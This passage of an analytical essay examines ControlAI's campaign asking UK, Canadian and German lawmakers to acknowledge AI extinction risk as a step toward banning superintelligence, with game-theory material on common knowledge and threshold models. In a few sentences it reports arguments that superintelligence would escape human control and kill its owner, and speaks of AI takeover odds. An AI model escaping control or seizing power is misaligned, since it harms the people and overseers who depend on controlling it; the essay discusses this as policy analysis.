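# Lawmakers' public acknowledgment of AI extinction risk as a first step towards a ban on superintelligence

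## What the strategy is and what lawmakers are asked to sign

Superintelligence, sometimes called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed human abilities across nearly all tasks. Prominent AI scientists and the heads of several leading AI companies have warned that AI could cause the death of all humans, a possibility known as extinction risk. Some campaigners conclude that governments should ban superintelligence through national laws or a treaty. ControlAI, which its *About Us* page describes as a non-profit with legal entities in Britain and the United States, shares that aim. In the United Kingdom, it first asked lawmakers to sign a short public statement about the danger rather than support a ban, reasoning that they will not prohibit something until they recognise its danger.

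*ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) sets out the organisation's "theory of change", the steps by which it expects its work to achieve its goal. First, decision-makers and the public become aware of the risk. Governments that understand the risk and feel public demand for action then pass national laws against developing superintelligence. Finally, a coalition of these governments makes international agreements modelled on nuclear non-proliferation and backed by inspections and sanctions. Miotti calls awareness "the necessary first step". A lawmaker's signature belongs to that early stage, so its value depends on whether the later stages follow from it.

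A reader also needs game theory's idea of common knowledge, in which everyone in a group knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, which is whatever most people know. Suppose forty members of a parliament have each read an alarming report about AI, and each believes she is the only one who took it seriously. All forty know about the risk, but none wants to be the first to give a speech on it. If all forty then sign a public list acknowledging the risk, each learns that the other thirty-nine take it seriously too, even though the list tells them nothing new about AI.

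ControlAI's staff use the phrase "common knowledge" somewhat loosely. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez gives "common knowledge of AI risks" as the purpose of the meetings she held with parliamentarians as a ControlAI policy advisor. But a private meeting informs only the people in it, and publishing the names of lawmakers who sign is the step that could make their knowledge common.

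### From one sentence in 2023 to a bill in 2026

ControlAI based its text on the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*. The Center, an American non-profit, asked scientists and public figures to sign a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It said it did this because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and because it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. This use of "common knowledge" is close to the strict sense, since the Center wanted people to know what others believed.

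Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed. So did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They committed themselves to no probability, no account of how the extinction would happen and no policy, which is presumably part of why people who disagree about all three could sign together. One member of the US Congress, Ted Lieu, was among them. According to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, he was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk when ControlAI started its own campaign. (lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest.)

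That campaign began in late 2024. ControlAI dates the start of its systematic briefings of UK lawmakers to November; other accounts date it to September or December. In these briefings, campaigners meet lawmakers or their staff, explain the risk and ask for support. lgonza describes the process as a funnel from outreach to briefing, signature, public statement and finally action in parliament.

In March 2025 the organisation published its general method. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps: draft policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then inform everyone who matters in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and persuade each of them to take a stance on those policies. The policies on offer include

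- a ban on the deliberate development of superintelligence,
- a prohibition on dangerous capabilities that could lead to it, such as automated AI research and hacking,
- a duty on companies to demonstrate, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities,
- licences for advanced AI development.

Anyone in any country may carry out the plan. The written plan includes the ban from the beginning, but in the UK pilot that ControlAI presents in the same document as proof of the approach, it asked lawmakers for much less. The idea of seeking acknowledgment first and a ban later comes more from what ControlAI did in Westminster, and how its staff have since explained it, than from the written plan.

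By the summer of 2026 the UK list had passed 125 names, and the ban had become the campaign's main focus. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to prohibit superintelligence. That month Miotti argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that only a worldwide prohibition, not a slowdown in development, would remove the threat. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill, and that the government had replied that it was not the right approach. Burnham has since warned a parliamentary committee that AI may soon improve itself beyond human control. The four guardrails he proposes in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* cover human control, openness about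 risks, independent checks and public benefit, but do not include a ban on superintelligence.

### Some terms of UK politics

The UK Parliament at Westminster has two chambers, the elected House of Commons, whose members are called MPs, and the unelected House of Lords, whose members are called peers. The Lords can revise and delay most legislation but seldom stop it. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also have their own elected legislatures (the Scottish Parliament, the Senedd and the Northern Ireland Assembly). These devolved legislatures make law on matters such as health and schools, while Westminster is responsible for national security. Just under a third of the parliamentarians whom García Martínez briefed up to May 2025 sat in a devolved legislature. ControlAI lists supporters from all these bodies together, so a total for "UK lawmakers" includes people who could not vote on a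 national ban.

An amendment is a proposed change to a bill that a chamber is already considering. A private member's bill is one introduced by an MP or peer who is not a minister. Such bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains when describing Sobel's bill. Members often introduce them anyway to raise awareness of an issue and pressure the government, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

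An Early Day Motion, which is weaker still, is a motion in the Commons that MPs sign to put a view on record, almost always without a debate. lgonza describes signing one as essentially adding one's name to a list. ControlAI's campaign statement has no parliamentary standing. Lawmakers who agree with it email ControlAI, which puts their names and photographs on its website.

### The UK statement

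In May 2026, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for the United Kingdom had four sentences in three short paragraphs. Descriptions of the campaign regularly overstate what the statement says.

In the statement's opening, signers affirm that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of top AI firms have called on the world to prioritise reducing "the risk of extinction from AI". The wording of that call comes from the Center for AI Safety's sentence, without its comparison to pandemics and nuclear war. The claim is accurate, since Hinton and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both signed that sentence in 2023 and won Nobel Prizes the year after. But it only reports what other people have said. Read strictly, a lawmaker who thought the scientists were badly wrong could sign it in good conscience.

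A politician who repeats a warning next to her own photograph, on the website of a group that exists to prevent extinction, implies that she takes the warning seriously. But if a journalist asks whether she really believes that AI will kill everyone, the wording lets her answer that she was citing Nobel laureates. An MP who says the same thing in her own words in the chamber can't give that answer. Both count as acknowledgment, meaning a public statement by a named lawmaker that AI poses an extinction risk, but the signature counts only by implication.

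In the next sentence, signers praise specialised AIs, such as those used in science and medicine, for their contributions to growth, innovation and public services. Signers lose nothing by doing so, and it lets them support the campaign without looking hostile to AI in general.

The next sentence, "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security," is the boldest claim in the text. Signers assert it in their own voice, with "would" rather than "could". Its strength depends on what superintelligence means, which the UK text doesn't define. If the word means AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, the sentence is a substantive prediction that a well-informed person might reject, for instance because she expects such systems to obey their makers. ControlAI, however, has tended to define superintelligence by its effects. Sobel's bill, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will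 The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can displace or circumvent the human authorities. That definition already includes the danger to security, so the claim becomes true almost by definition, and the open questions are whether anyone can build such a system and when.

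The sentence about extinction refers to "AI", while the one about security refers to "superintelligent AI". The signer never states in any of the four sentences that superintelligence could cause human extinction, although the whole campaign depends on that claim.

The statement ends with its request, saying that the UK can gain the benefits of AI and reduce its risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The promise comes from Labour's 2024 election manifesto, which CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes as pledging "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Lawmakers who sign are therefore asking the government to keep its own promise, one that Labour MPs were themselves elected on. They are not asking for a ban, and compulsory safety tests or a licensing scheme would fully satisfy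 the request. ControlAI makes its larger request separately, further down the same page, where it invites lawmakers to sponsor a draft bill. They can sign the statement without sponsoring the bill.

Several descriptions of the campaign differ from the statement's text. ControlAI's 2025 plan counted signers as "recognizing extinction risks from AI", which attributes to them a claim that the statement only reports. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, presented it as a campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat, which the statement does not request. Luciana Berger, a peer and signer whom Ahmed interviewed, did want that recognition, along with serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, which the statement does not mention. lgonza rates signing as a high-commitment request, in a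 scheme where the example of high commitment is publicly backing specific legislation. That rating seems too high, since the statement names no legislation, even if the subject was an odd one for a politician to raise in 2024.

### Statements that ask for a ban

Other campaigners have put the demand first. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a 30-word statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* gives the text and the preamble, where human extinction appears at the end of a list of concerns that starts with economic obsolescence. Several British and European parliamentarians signed. A signer of that statement asks for a prohibition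 without having to say anything about extinction, which is nearly the reverse of what ControlAI asked for in Westminster. (Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, insisted that it was not a ban "in the usual sense", since developers could end it by showing that their systems were safe.)

In Canada, ControlAI asks for both things at once. As of June 2026, its *Campaign Statement* for Canada begins by defining superintelligent AI systems as ones that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upset international stability. Most of that phrasing also appears in an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill that one of ControlAI's supporters proposed in March 2026, so the organisation seems to have settled on it. The statement again attributes the extinction warning to laureates, scientists and company heads, but words it more strongly. Signers of the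 2023 sentence agreed that extinction from AI deserved priority alongside nuclear war, while the Canadian version says they have warned of a risk "on par with nuclear war", which is a claim about the size of the danger.

Signers then state their own view that protecting Canadians from superintelligence must be a national security priority and that Canada should negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit its development. Supporters include Liberals, Conservatives and senators, and one MP signed on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs.

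A Canadian signature is therefore a much larger commitment than a British one, and a campaign total that adds the two together mixes different things. Acknowledgment is also less clearly a first step in Canada. ControlAI says that its Canadian briefings cover both the extinction risk and the need for an international coalition to prevent superintelligence, so lawmakers there hear about both in the same meeting and sign for both with the same email. Some testimony still puts acknowledgment first. A witness before a committee of the House of Commons of Canada recommended that the government publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction risk and then begin negotiating an international prohibition. But that recommendation was for acknowledgment by the government, which is very different from a backbencher's signature.

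The German statement is harder to use as evidence. In April 2026, the English version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany was the Canadian text with "Canadians" changed to "Germans", but its final demand still began "Canada should negotiate". The page also invited members of the House of Lords to sign. It named one supporter, Matthias David Mieves. Presumably ControlAI meant Germany to negotiate the ban, and Mieves may well have agreed to a corrected or a German text. In January, ControlAI described milder aims in the German parliament's lobby register. Its entry under the heading *Sichere KI-Entwicklung* (2026) ("safe AI development") listed safety standards and oversight mechanisms for advanced AI and did not mention a prohibition.

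## The argument for seeking acknowledgment before a ban

Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, give ControlAI's fullest account of why it starts with awareness and public support. They wrote it for prospective donors. Their argument has seven premises, though they don't number them:

1. A ban would be expensive. Countries would have to slow down general-purpose AI, give up economic and military advantages, and use costly incentives and penalties to bring in reluctant countries.
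2. The executive branch, which negotiates treaties, rarely takes a bold position on its own initiative. It follows "prevailing social currents", meaning what officials hear from colleagues, advisers, family, the press, legislators and voters.
3. Awareness must therefore be widespread. If only a small faction asks for a ban, governments will ignore the faction or push it out.
4. Awareness must also concern extinction in particular. People who are vaguely uneasy about AI will settle for half-measures once they see the costs.
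5. Most lawmakers have never heard anyone explain the extinction risk.
6. Most of them care once someone does.
7. Each lawmaker who takes a public stand makes the next one easier to win.

Campaigners should therefore brief lawmakers one at a time, ask each for a public statement, and press for the ban as support builds.

These claims are nearly all empirical, except for part of the claim about half-measures. A researcher could observe whether officials with vague worries settle for less than a ban, but whether those lesser measures would keep people alive depends on AI itself, and someone who thinks licensing could work wouldn't call it a half-measure. In Britain, an early case, Burnham's warning about self-improving AI was fairly specific, and his government still chose guardrails over a ban. ControlAI could reply that he has not yet spoken of extinction, or that specific awareness is necessary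 but not sufficient.

Even if every premise is true, it follows only that lawmakers must understand the danger before they will ban superintelligence. Campaigners could still ask for acknowledgment and a ban in the same meeting, as ControlAI does in Canada. The case for separate requests is practical. Miotti and colleagues explain that when a goal is too distant to tackle directly, they pick the most ambitious intermediate goal that they can act on and count. A lawmaker's published name meets both conditions, because a campaigner can ask for one at the end of every meeting and add it to the total. Alfour has described his aim as a series of public political acts, each harder and more important than the last.

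The three authors compare this method to a sales funnel. They say the number of supporters is so clear a measure that a manager can tell a new graduate to "make it go up" with no danger that the graduate will misjudge progress. That is too confident, because the number can also rise when campaigners approach the most sympathetic lawmakers or write a milder statement, and neither brings a ban closer. An experiment would be a better guide. Campaigners could ask some lawmakers, chosen at random, for a statement only and ask the others for a statement and a ban together, then compare support for a ban in the two groups a year later. ControlAI's British and Canadian campaigns differ in too many other ways to show which approach works better.

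An individual politician can propose a ban before most of Congress acknowledges the danger, as Bernie Sanders did in September 2026 when he announced a bill for a permanent ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for one. But ControlAI's premises are about what it takes to pass and enforce a ban, which is much harder than proposing one.

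### Alfour's four steps

Alfour, who devised the Direct Institutional Plan, divides the work of winning someone over into four steps:

1. Attention: reach the person. ControlAI uses adverts for the public and unsolicited emails for politicians.
2. Information: explain the situation. Politicians get a briefing in person.
3. Persuasion: get the person to care.
4. Action: get the person to do something about it.

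He considers persuasion the easiest step, and ControlAI more or less skips it, because people already want to stay alive. He thinks campaigns get stuck on attention, information and action. He complains that most AI policy organisations assume the opposite and worry about respectability and the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without looking extreme. Some of their experts warned ControlAI that it could not talk to politicians about extinction. The warning was wrong at least in Britain, where ControlAI had 125 signatures by May 2026, according to lgonza.

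Miotti and colleagues base their claim that lawmakers haven't heard about extinction risk on ControlAI's own meetings with them, more than 300 by their count. Most of the lawmakers had never had the risk explained to them or heard of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Miotti and colleagues blame AI experts and company heads, who they think are less frank in public than in private. Their example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who once wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a US senator asked whether he had been thinking of jobs, Altman talked about employment and did not correct the senator.

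Lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email asking for one, so 300 meetings can't show how the rest would react. A survey of a whole parliament could show how many members have heard of the risk. To learn whether those who haven't would care, someone would have to brief a random sample of them, including those who would normally decline.

Whether persuasion is easy also depends on what a lawmaker has to do afterwards. One critic of Alfour's account divides political actions into fake and real ones. Information may be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, the critic argues, but lawmakers won't pass a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money unless they accept the worldview behind it. Alfour replied that this was easy to say once the statements existed and the laws did not. He has a point, but the distinction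 can still be tested. If persuasion is easy, lawmakers who signed after one meeting should also be willing to do something politically risky, such as voting against their party, or to use a rare chance to introduce a bill. If most of them refuse, the hard part of persuasion remains, and Alfour has only relabeled it as action.

Miotti and colleagues come close to making the same criticism. They write that politicians don't care that a scientist once signed a single statement, because someone who feared "the literal annihilation of the entire human race" would do more than that. To politicians, one signature sounds "weak and almost fake". A minister could say the same about an MP who signed ControlAI's statement and never mentioned the subject again. ControlAI seems to have noticed the problem, since it later began counting speeches, articles and interviews in which a lawmaker it had briefed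 explicitly mentioned AI extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. The UK count was 21 when about 120 lawmakers had signed.

### Political will as a series of levels

A similar diagnosis comes from outside ControlAI. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, and has spent two years meeting officials in European and international institutions. Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, argues that governments already know of useful safety measures and don't apply them because the people in charge mostly don't believe in the problem. (His think tank does this kind of advocacy, and he tells readers to discount his view accordingly.) He pictures a policymaker moving through four levels:

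- Level 0: aware that serious people think there is a big problem.
- Level 1: convinced that AI poses an existential risk.
- Level 2: engaged, and actively pushing for protection against that risk.
- Level 3: a champion, who pushes for safety even at some cost or in isolation.

Political will, on this account, is how far the people who set, enforce and narrate policy have moved through these levels. Segerie estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums had not reached Level 0. A reader who works in policy advocacy found the gaps between the levels uneven and proposed eight instead, which Segerie accepted:

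- Level 0, clueless: not aware of existential risks from AI.
- Level 1, uninterested: aware of the idea, but not that serious people think it a big problem.
- Level 2, interested: aware that serious people think so.
- Level 3, privately concerned: agrees with them in private.
- Level 4, publicly concerned: has said so on the public record.
- Level 5, active: has taken at least one step to reduce the risk.
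- Level 6, committed: keeps pushing to reduce the risk, even when this is hard work or politically expensive.
- Level 7, champion: gets fellow politicians to take the risk more seriously, by example, argument or instruction.

Acknowledgment belongs at Level 4. ControlAI's British statement fits there only loosely, because it mentions extinction only by reporting other people's warnings. Taken literally, signing it shows that a lawmaker has reached Level 2, or Level 0 on Segerie's original scale. The longer list also makes clear that a politician could skip a level by going on the public record without ever agreeing in private. Anonymous interviews with signers would show how often that happens.

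Segerie spells out a reason, left mostly implicit by ControlAI, to seek understanding before legislation. Officials who adopt a recommendation without understanding its rationale can't defend it when it becomes inconvenient or circumstances change. Enforcement also depends on officials. He fears that the European Union's AI Act could produce no meaningful penalties, even against companies that plainly break it, and he points to the weak enforcement of the EU's law on social media platforms. A ban on superintelligence would be far more inconvenient than either law, so this seems to me the best argument for seeking acknowledgment first, though it concerns the beliefs of officials and regulators more than those of backbenchers.

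Segerie disagrees with ControlAI about how much one conversation achieves. Miotti and colleagues find that "a single honest conversation" is often enough to win someone's support. Segerie expects "almost nothing" from a half-hour with a minister's chief of staff, and cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved voters' attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. They may be describing different situations, since doorstep canvassers often meet people with a settled opinion, while ControlAI mostly meets lawmakers with none. They also have different goals. A signature needs only a moment's agreement, whereas Segerie wants officials to change how they spend their time, and he thinks they must hear the case repeatedly from several independent people before they do.

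They also differ on how many people must know. ControlAI wants awareness throughout society. Segerie concentrates on the 100 or so people who set the direction of policy and the 1,000 around them, because he thinks public opinion influences policymakers slowly and weakly. He notes that polls had shown majority support for AI regulation in the United States for some time, but the White House had largely not acted on it. In France, CeSIA helped bring about a video on superintelligence that drew five million views, but CeSIA's concrete policy wins followed face-to-face conversations. One reader objected that elected politicians need votes, so public concern must eventually reach them. That is plausible over several elections, but less so over the few years both organisations think are left.

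Some policymakers have heard the case and dismissed it. Segerie cites Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst, who observed after the AI summit in Delhi that global policy circles treat talk of very powerful AI as impolite and slightly discrediting because they hear it as an American imperialist idea. Segerie blames distrust of the messenger and recommends advocates with no ties to American companies. He may be right, but these policymakers need persuasion, the step that Alfour skips.

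Others would rather wait for an accident to persuade officials, as crashes did for aviation safety. Segerie replies that officials draw the right lesson from an accident only if someone has prepared them for it. He cites Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments. It made cyberattacks easier to discuss in his meetings with ministers' advisers, but the discussions did not go beyond cyberattacks.

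### Does each supporter help to win the next?

Miotti says that support compounds in two ways. Within a country, each new supporter makes other lawmakers more aware of the issue and a little more likely to accept a meeting and sign. Across countries, campaigners can cite earlier successes, though Miotti calls this effect slight. ControlAI started from nothing in Britain, but in Canada, Germany and the United States it could open by saying that dozens of British lawmakers had already signed.

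The early figures fit his account. In its pilot, ControlAI won over more than one in three of the lawmakers it briefed, and by early 2026 it reported about one in two. But Miotti says the briefing improves every week, and a better briefing would raise the rate even if no lawmaker cared who else had signed. The most sympathetic lawmakers probably sign early, which would lower the rate over time and could hide a real effect. To separate these causes, campaigners could show the list of supporters to a random half of lawmakers before asking them to sign, and to the other half only afterwards.

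### The odds ControlAI gives itself

Miotti and colleagues put the chance of an international ban at about 10% if ControlAI has $50 million a year, and about 30% if it has around $500 million. They say that these probabilities come "mostly" from gut feeling, after considering six hurdles:

- ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing extremely fast.
- Its cautious estimates of what money buys, such as advert views per dollar, turn out to be right.
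- The approach works at the larger scale, and donors keep paying if a ban takes more than a year.
- The issue becomes one of the ten most salient in the United States and in two or three other major countries.
- Governments that champion the ban understand the risk well enough to pursue measures that work.
- The major powers, including the United States and China, join and try to enforce the ban globally, or the countries that do join are strong enough to deter the others.

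If a ban must clear all six hurdles, a 10% chance overall means an average chance of about 68% at each hurdle, given success at the ones before it. A 30% chance overall means about 82%. Those are high figures for hurdles that include either Chinese and American participation or a coalition able to deter both countries.

Some of the planning is more concrete. With $50 million, the authors expect to hire about 18 people to brief the US Congress, enough in principle to meet every member within three to six months. They would also match their British effort in the other G7 countries and the European Union's institutions, and buy around two billion advert views in the United States, ten times their current reach. They can check these estimates as they spend, but there is no comparable record of meetings and adverts leading to a treaty.

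They think a relatively small budget could succeed because almost nobody wants to die, so the campaign faces no real opposing interest. They describe $50 million as at least an order of magnitude below what campaigns on other major issues spend, but the examples they cite, from about $185 million on marijuana legalisation to about $400 million on abortion, are only four to eight times as large. A bigger weakness is that people who don't want to die can still oppose the campaign if they think extinction is unlikely, or claim to. Miotti expects opponents to spend heavily. He notes that lobbyists in Washington received nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and that a political fund opposed to AI regulation has raised more than $125 million for elections. He says his estimate already allows for more such spending, but he doesn't say how much it lowers the odds.

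Polls can track at least one hurdle, the issue's salience. Segerie reports that about 1% of respondents name AI when Gallup asks an open question about America's most important problem, but that its salience is climbing fast.

### Could briefings start a race?

People who learn that a technology is dangerous and powerful may decide to build it before anyone else does. If lawmakers react that way, the campaign could make extinction more likely even if every premise about awareness is true.

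Critics of ControlAI say that awareness of AI risk has already led people to build AI. Elon Musk worried about extinction from AI and then helped to found OpenAI. Dario Amodei knew the same arguments and then founded Anthropic. The critics add that governments are only dimly aware that AI could be a superweapon, and that briefings may teach them this. One defender of the plan said that politics had worked reasonably well for limiting nuclear weapons, and another reader replied that politics had also worked very well for creating them.

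ControlAI's side replies that the founders did what could have been expected from their careers anyway. Altman, an entrepreneur, started a business, and Amodei, an AI researcher, did AI research. In a democracy, many people share each decision, and a group who understand that they might all die should lean towards caution. ControlAI also argues that superintelligence would not give its owner power, since it would escape control and probably kill the owner too.

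Critics reply that a politician's job is to get power, so if careers predict behaviour, politicians who learn about AI will want it for the military and for social control. This objection uses ControlAI's reasoning about entrepreneurs against its own plan, and the appeal to shared decisions doesn't fully answer it. Shared decisions make any drastic change harder, including an expensive ban, so they favour the status quo, in which companies are building more powerful AI.

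A lawmaker who remembers only that superintelligence matters for national security might want her own country to have it first, whereas one who concludes that nobody could control it has no reason to race. Miotti and colleagues accept that vague awareness is "sometimes actively harmful", yet the British statement says that superintelligence would compromise security without explaining that nobody could control it. Luciana Berger, who signed it, also wanted Britain to invest in its own AI capabilities. According to Segerie, the main political response to Mythos in the European Union was a push for technological sovereignty, while safety seemed to become even less of a priority. Neither case involves a government racing to build superintelligence, but both point in the direction that critics fear. Researchers could test the objection by comparing how often briefed lawmakers and similar unbriefed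 ones later call for restrictions or for more national AI capability.

The critics instead propose a mass movement strong enough to overrule elites. Miotti agrees that only a strong public movement driving regulation can succeed, and says that ControlAI informs the public as well as lawmakers. The two sides disagree about whether lawmakers will support that movement or have to be defeated by it.

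### Could awareness make the problem worse, or fix the wrong law in place?

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a more general version of this argument. He calls it "pessimization" when an organisation nominally devoted to a goal ends up causing the opposite, and he thinks activist groups are especially prone to it. In Segerie's paraphrase, raising awareness has this effect when advocates lack concrete proposals, because the energy they create goes into racing and founding new AI companies.

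*"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* replies that ordinary mistakes explain most of Ngo's cases, and that activists learn more from examining each mistake than from attributing them all to a general curse. That is sensible advice, but an ordinary mistake could still start a race.

Segerie partly accepts Ngo's argument. He thinks the main error is spreading awareness without asking for anything, and that advocates can now avoid it because they have clear requests ready, such as enforcing the European code of practice for AI companies. By that standard, ControlAI's British approach is riskier than its Canadian one, because British signers ask for unspecified binding regulation while Canadian signers ask for an international prohibition. Starting with a mild request may win more signatures, but it gives newly worried lawmakers less guidance about what to do.

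Ball objects that early policy locks in the wrong frame. He takes superintelligence fairly seriously, as Segerie describes him, but expects a bias towards action to produce bad rules that are hard to undo. He also considers the US government incompetent and self-serving enough that light regulation is safer. Segerie traces their disagreement to the probability of catastrophe, which campaign records can't establish. He argues that if the chance of an AI takeover is about one in two, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a bad law. Ball thinks the chance is low, and if it were one in a thousand, for example, his caution would be much easier to defend.

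A statement of concern commits a government to much less than a law does, so Ball's objection is stronger against a ban than against acknowledgment. This gives someone who is unsure about the right policy a reason to seek acknowledgment first. The objection still has some force against acknowledgment, because the wording of statements can carry over into proposed legislation. ControlAI's description of superintelligence as a threat to national security has already moved from its campaign material into an amendment and a bill. Miotti says that a ban would need continual maintenance as technology changes, and that he doesn't know whether humanity should eventually build superintelligence under better institutions. He also concedes that a coalition strong enough to pass a ban might include people who want to prohibit other technologies. He would consider that a bad outcome, though better than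 extinction, and gives it as one reason for keeping ControlAI's message narrow.

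## What theory says about common knowledge and cheap talk

ControlAI expects each lawmaker's public support to make the next lawmaker easier to win. Philosophers, economists and sociologists have used models of people who wait for one another before acting to predict when such a chain will form and when it will stall. Their work also contains the most exact version of a frequent complaint about the campaign, that signatures are "cheap talk", meaning statements a speaker can make without giving anything up or committing to anything.

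### Why ten worried lawmakers can all stay silent

Imagine ten lawmakers who all privately worry that AI could kill everyone. Each would raise the subject in the chamber if at least five of the others shared her worry. But they have never discussed it, and each believes that only two others are worried, so all ten say nothing. If a public list named all ten as worried, each would see that she had nine worried colleagues, more than the five she needs, and they would speak.

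Ten confidential letters would correct the same mistake, so whether the list has to be public depends on what each lawmaker is waiting for. If she only wants to know that her worry isn't eccentric, a letter naming the other nine is enough. But suppose she fears ridicule and wants five others to speak too. She learns from her letter that nine colleagues are worried, but not that they received letters as well. For all she knows, each of them still thinks hardly anyone agrees and will keep quiet. So she keeps quiet, and the other nine do the same for the same reason. A second round of letters, reporting that everyone received the first, would leave a similar doubt, because nobody would know who else had received the second.

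The formal definition of common knowledge captures this endless series of doubts. Let A be the fact that all ten are worried.

- Level 1: each of the ten knows A.
- Level 2: each of the ten knows that level 1 holds.
- Level 3: each of the ten knows that level 2 holds, and so on without end.

Philosophers call level 1 on its own "mutual knowledge". A is common knowledge only if every level holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) credits David Lewis with the first full philosophical analysis, in his book *Convention* (1969). Lewis saw that nobody can hold infinitely many thoughts, so he looked for a short list of conditions that would generate every level. They require a public fact, such as an announcement, that everyone knows. Anyone who knows this fact must be able to tell that everyone else knows it too, and must be able to infer A from it. If people also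 know that they all reason in the same way, every level follows. Each person then has reason to believe the higher levels, even if she never thinks about them.

ControlAI's web page of names and photographs easily meets the first condition for lawmakers who have visited it. The second is harder to meet because a lawmaker who looks at the page can't tell whether her colleagues have, so for her it may work more like a confidential letter. A newspaper letter with all the names, or a debate in which signers speak one after another, comes closer to what Lewis described. So does a briefing, if lawmakers know that campaigners show everyone the same list.

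The political scientist Michael Chwe has written about this difference between reaching many people and letting them know that they have all been reached. *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (Chwe 1998) argues that people need common knowledge to solve coordination problems, in which each person wants to act only if others do. Chwe uses the idea to explain why companies advertise "social" goods, whose appeal depends on other people's choices, on popular and expensive television shows, where each viewer knows that many others are watching the same advert. He also applies it to mass ceremonies, to which he returned in *Rational Ritual* (2001). *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities* gives the example of a president's inauguration, where the ceremony matters less than the fact that everyone watching knows that everyone else is watching. By this reasoning, a campaign that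 wants common knowledge should care about how conspicuous its list is, as well as how long it is.

Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge", because what everyone believes in this way might be false. The British list can make it common knowledge that certain lawmakers signed, but readers may also infer that all of them fear extinction. The statement only reports that scientists and company heads have warned of it. If the inference is wrong about many signers, the list has created a shared false belief, which a few frank interviews could correct.

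### Silence after an announcement

An old puzzle shows how much a public announcement can add to what everyone already knows. Several people have eaten ribs, and two have sauce on their faces. Each diner can see every face but her own, so everybody already knows that at least one person is messy. The cook announces this anyway and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner reasons that if her own face were clean, the other messy diner would have seen only clean faces and wiped his own at once. He didn't, so she concludes that hers is messy, and both wipe their faces at the second ring.

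Lawmakers can learn as much from the silence after a public statement as from the statement itself. Before a list of signers exists, a lawmaker can suppose that a colleague is silent because they feel alone. Once forty names are public, that explanation no longer holds. If none of the forty then speaks, each has reason to conclude that the others were never very willing to. A list that nobody follows up could therefore leave its signers more discouraged than before.

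Common knowledge also makes joint action possible without guaranteeing it. Suppose the ten lawmakers' worry is common knowledge among them, and each will speak only if she expects five others to. They could all speak, but if each expects the others to stay silent, they will all stay silent and the expectation will prove correct. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling found that such situations can have several stable outcomes. The ten need a reason to expect one another to speak, such as a scheduled debate or a bill with a date attached.

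### Threshold models

In the example so far, all ten lawmakers have needed the same number of companions. Real people differ, and *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Mark Granovetter, 1978) showed that small differences can decide the result. In Granovetter's model, a person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before she will. If the ten lawmakers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the one with threshold 0 speaks unprompted. That prompts the one with threshold 1, those two prompt the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

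If the lawmaker with a threshold of 2 had a threshold of 3 instead, and everyone else's stayed the same, the first two lawmakers would still speak. The process would then stop because no one would have a threshold of 2, leaving two speakers instead of ten. The average threshold would rise from 4.5 to 4.6.

Granovetter gives a general rule. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have acted by time t. Then

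r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

because the people who act next are exactly those whose thresholds the current total has reached. The process ends at the first point where F(r) = r. In the altered group, two lawmakers have thresholds of 2 or lower and two have spoken, so nothing further happens.

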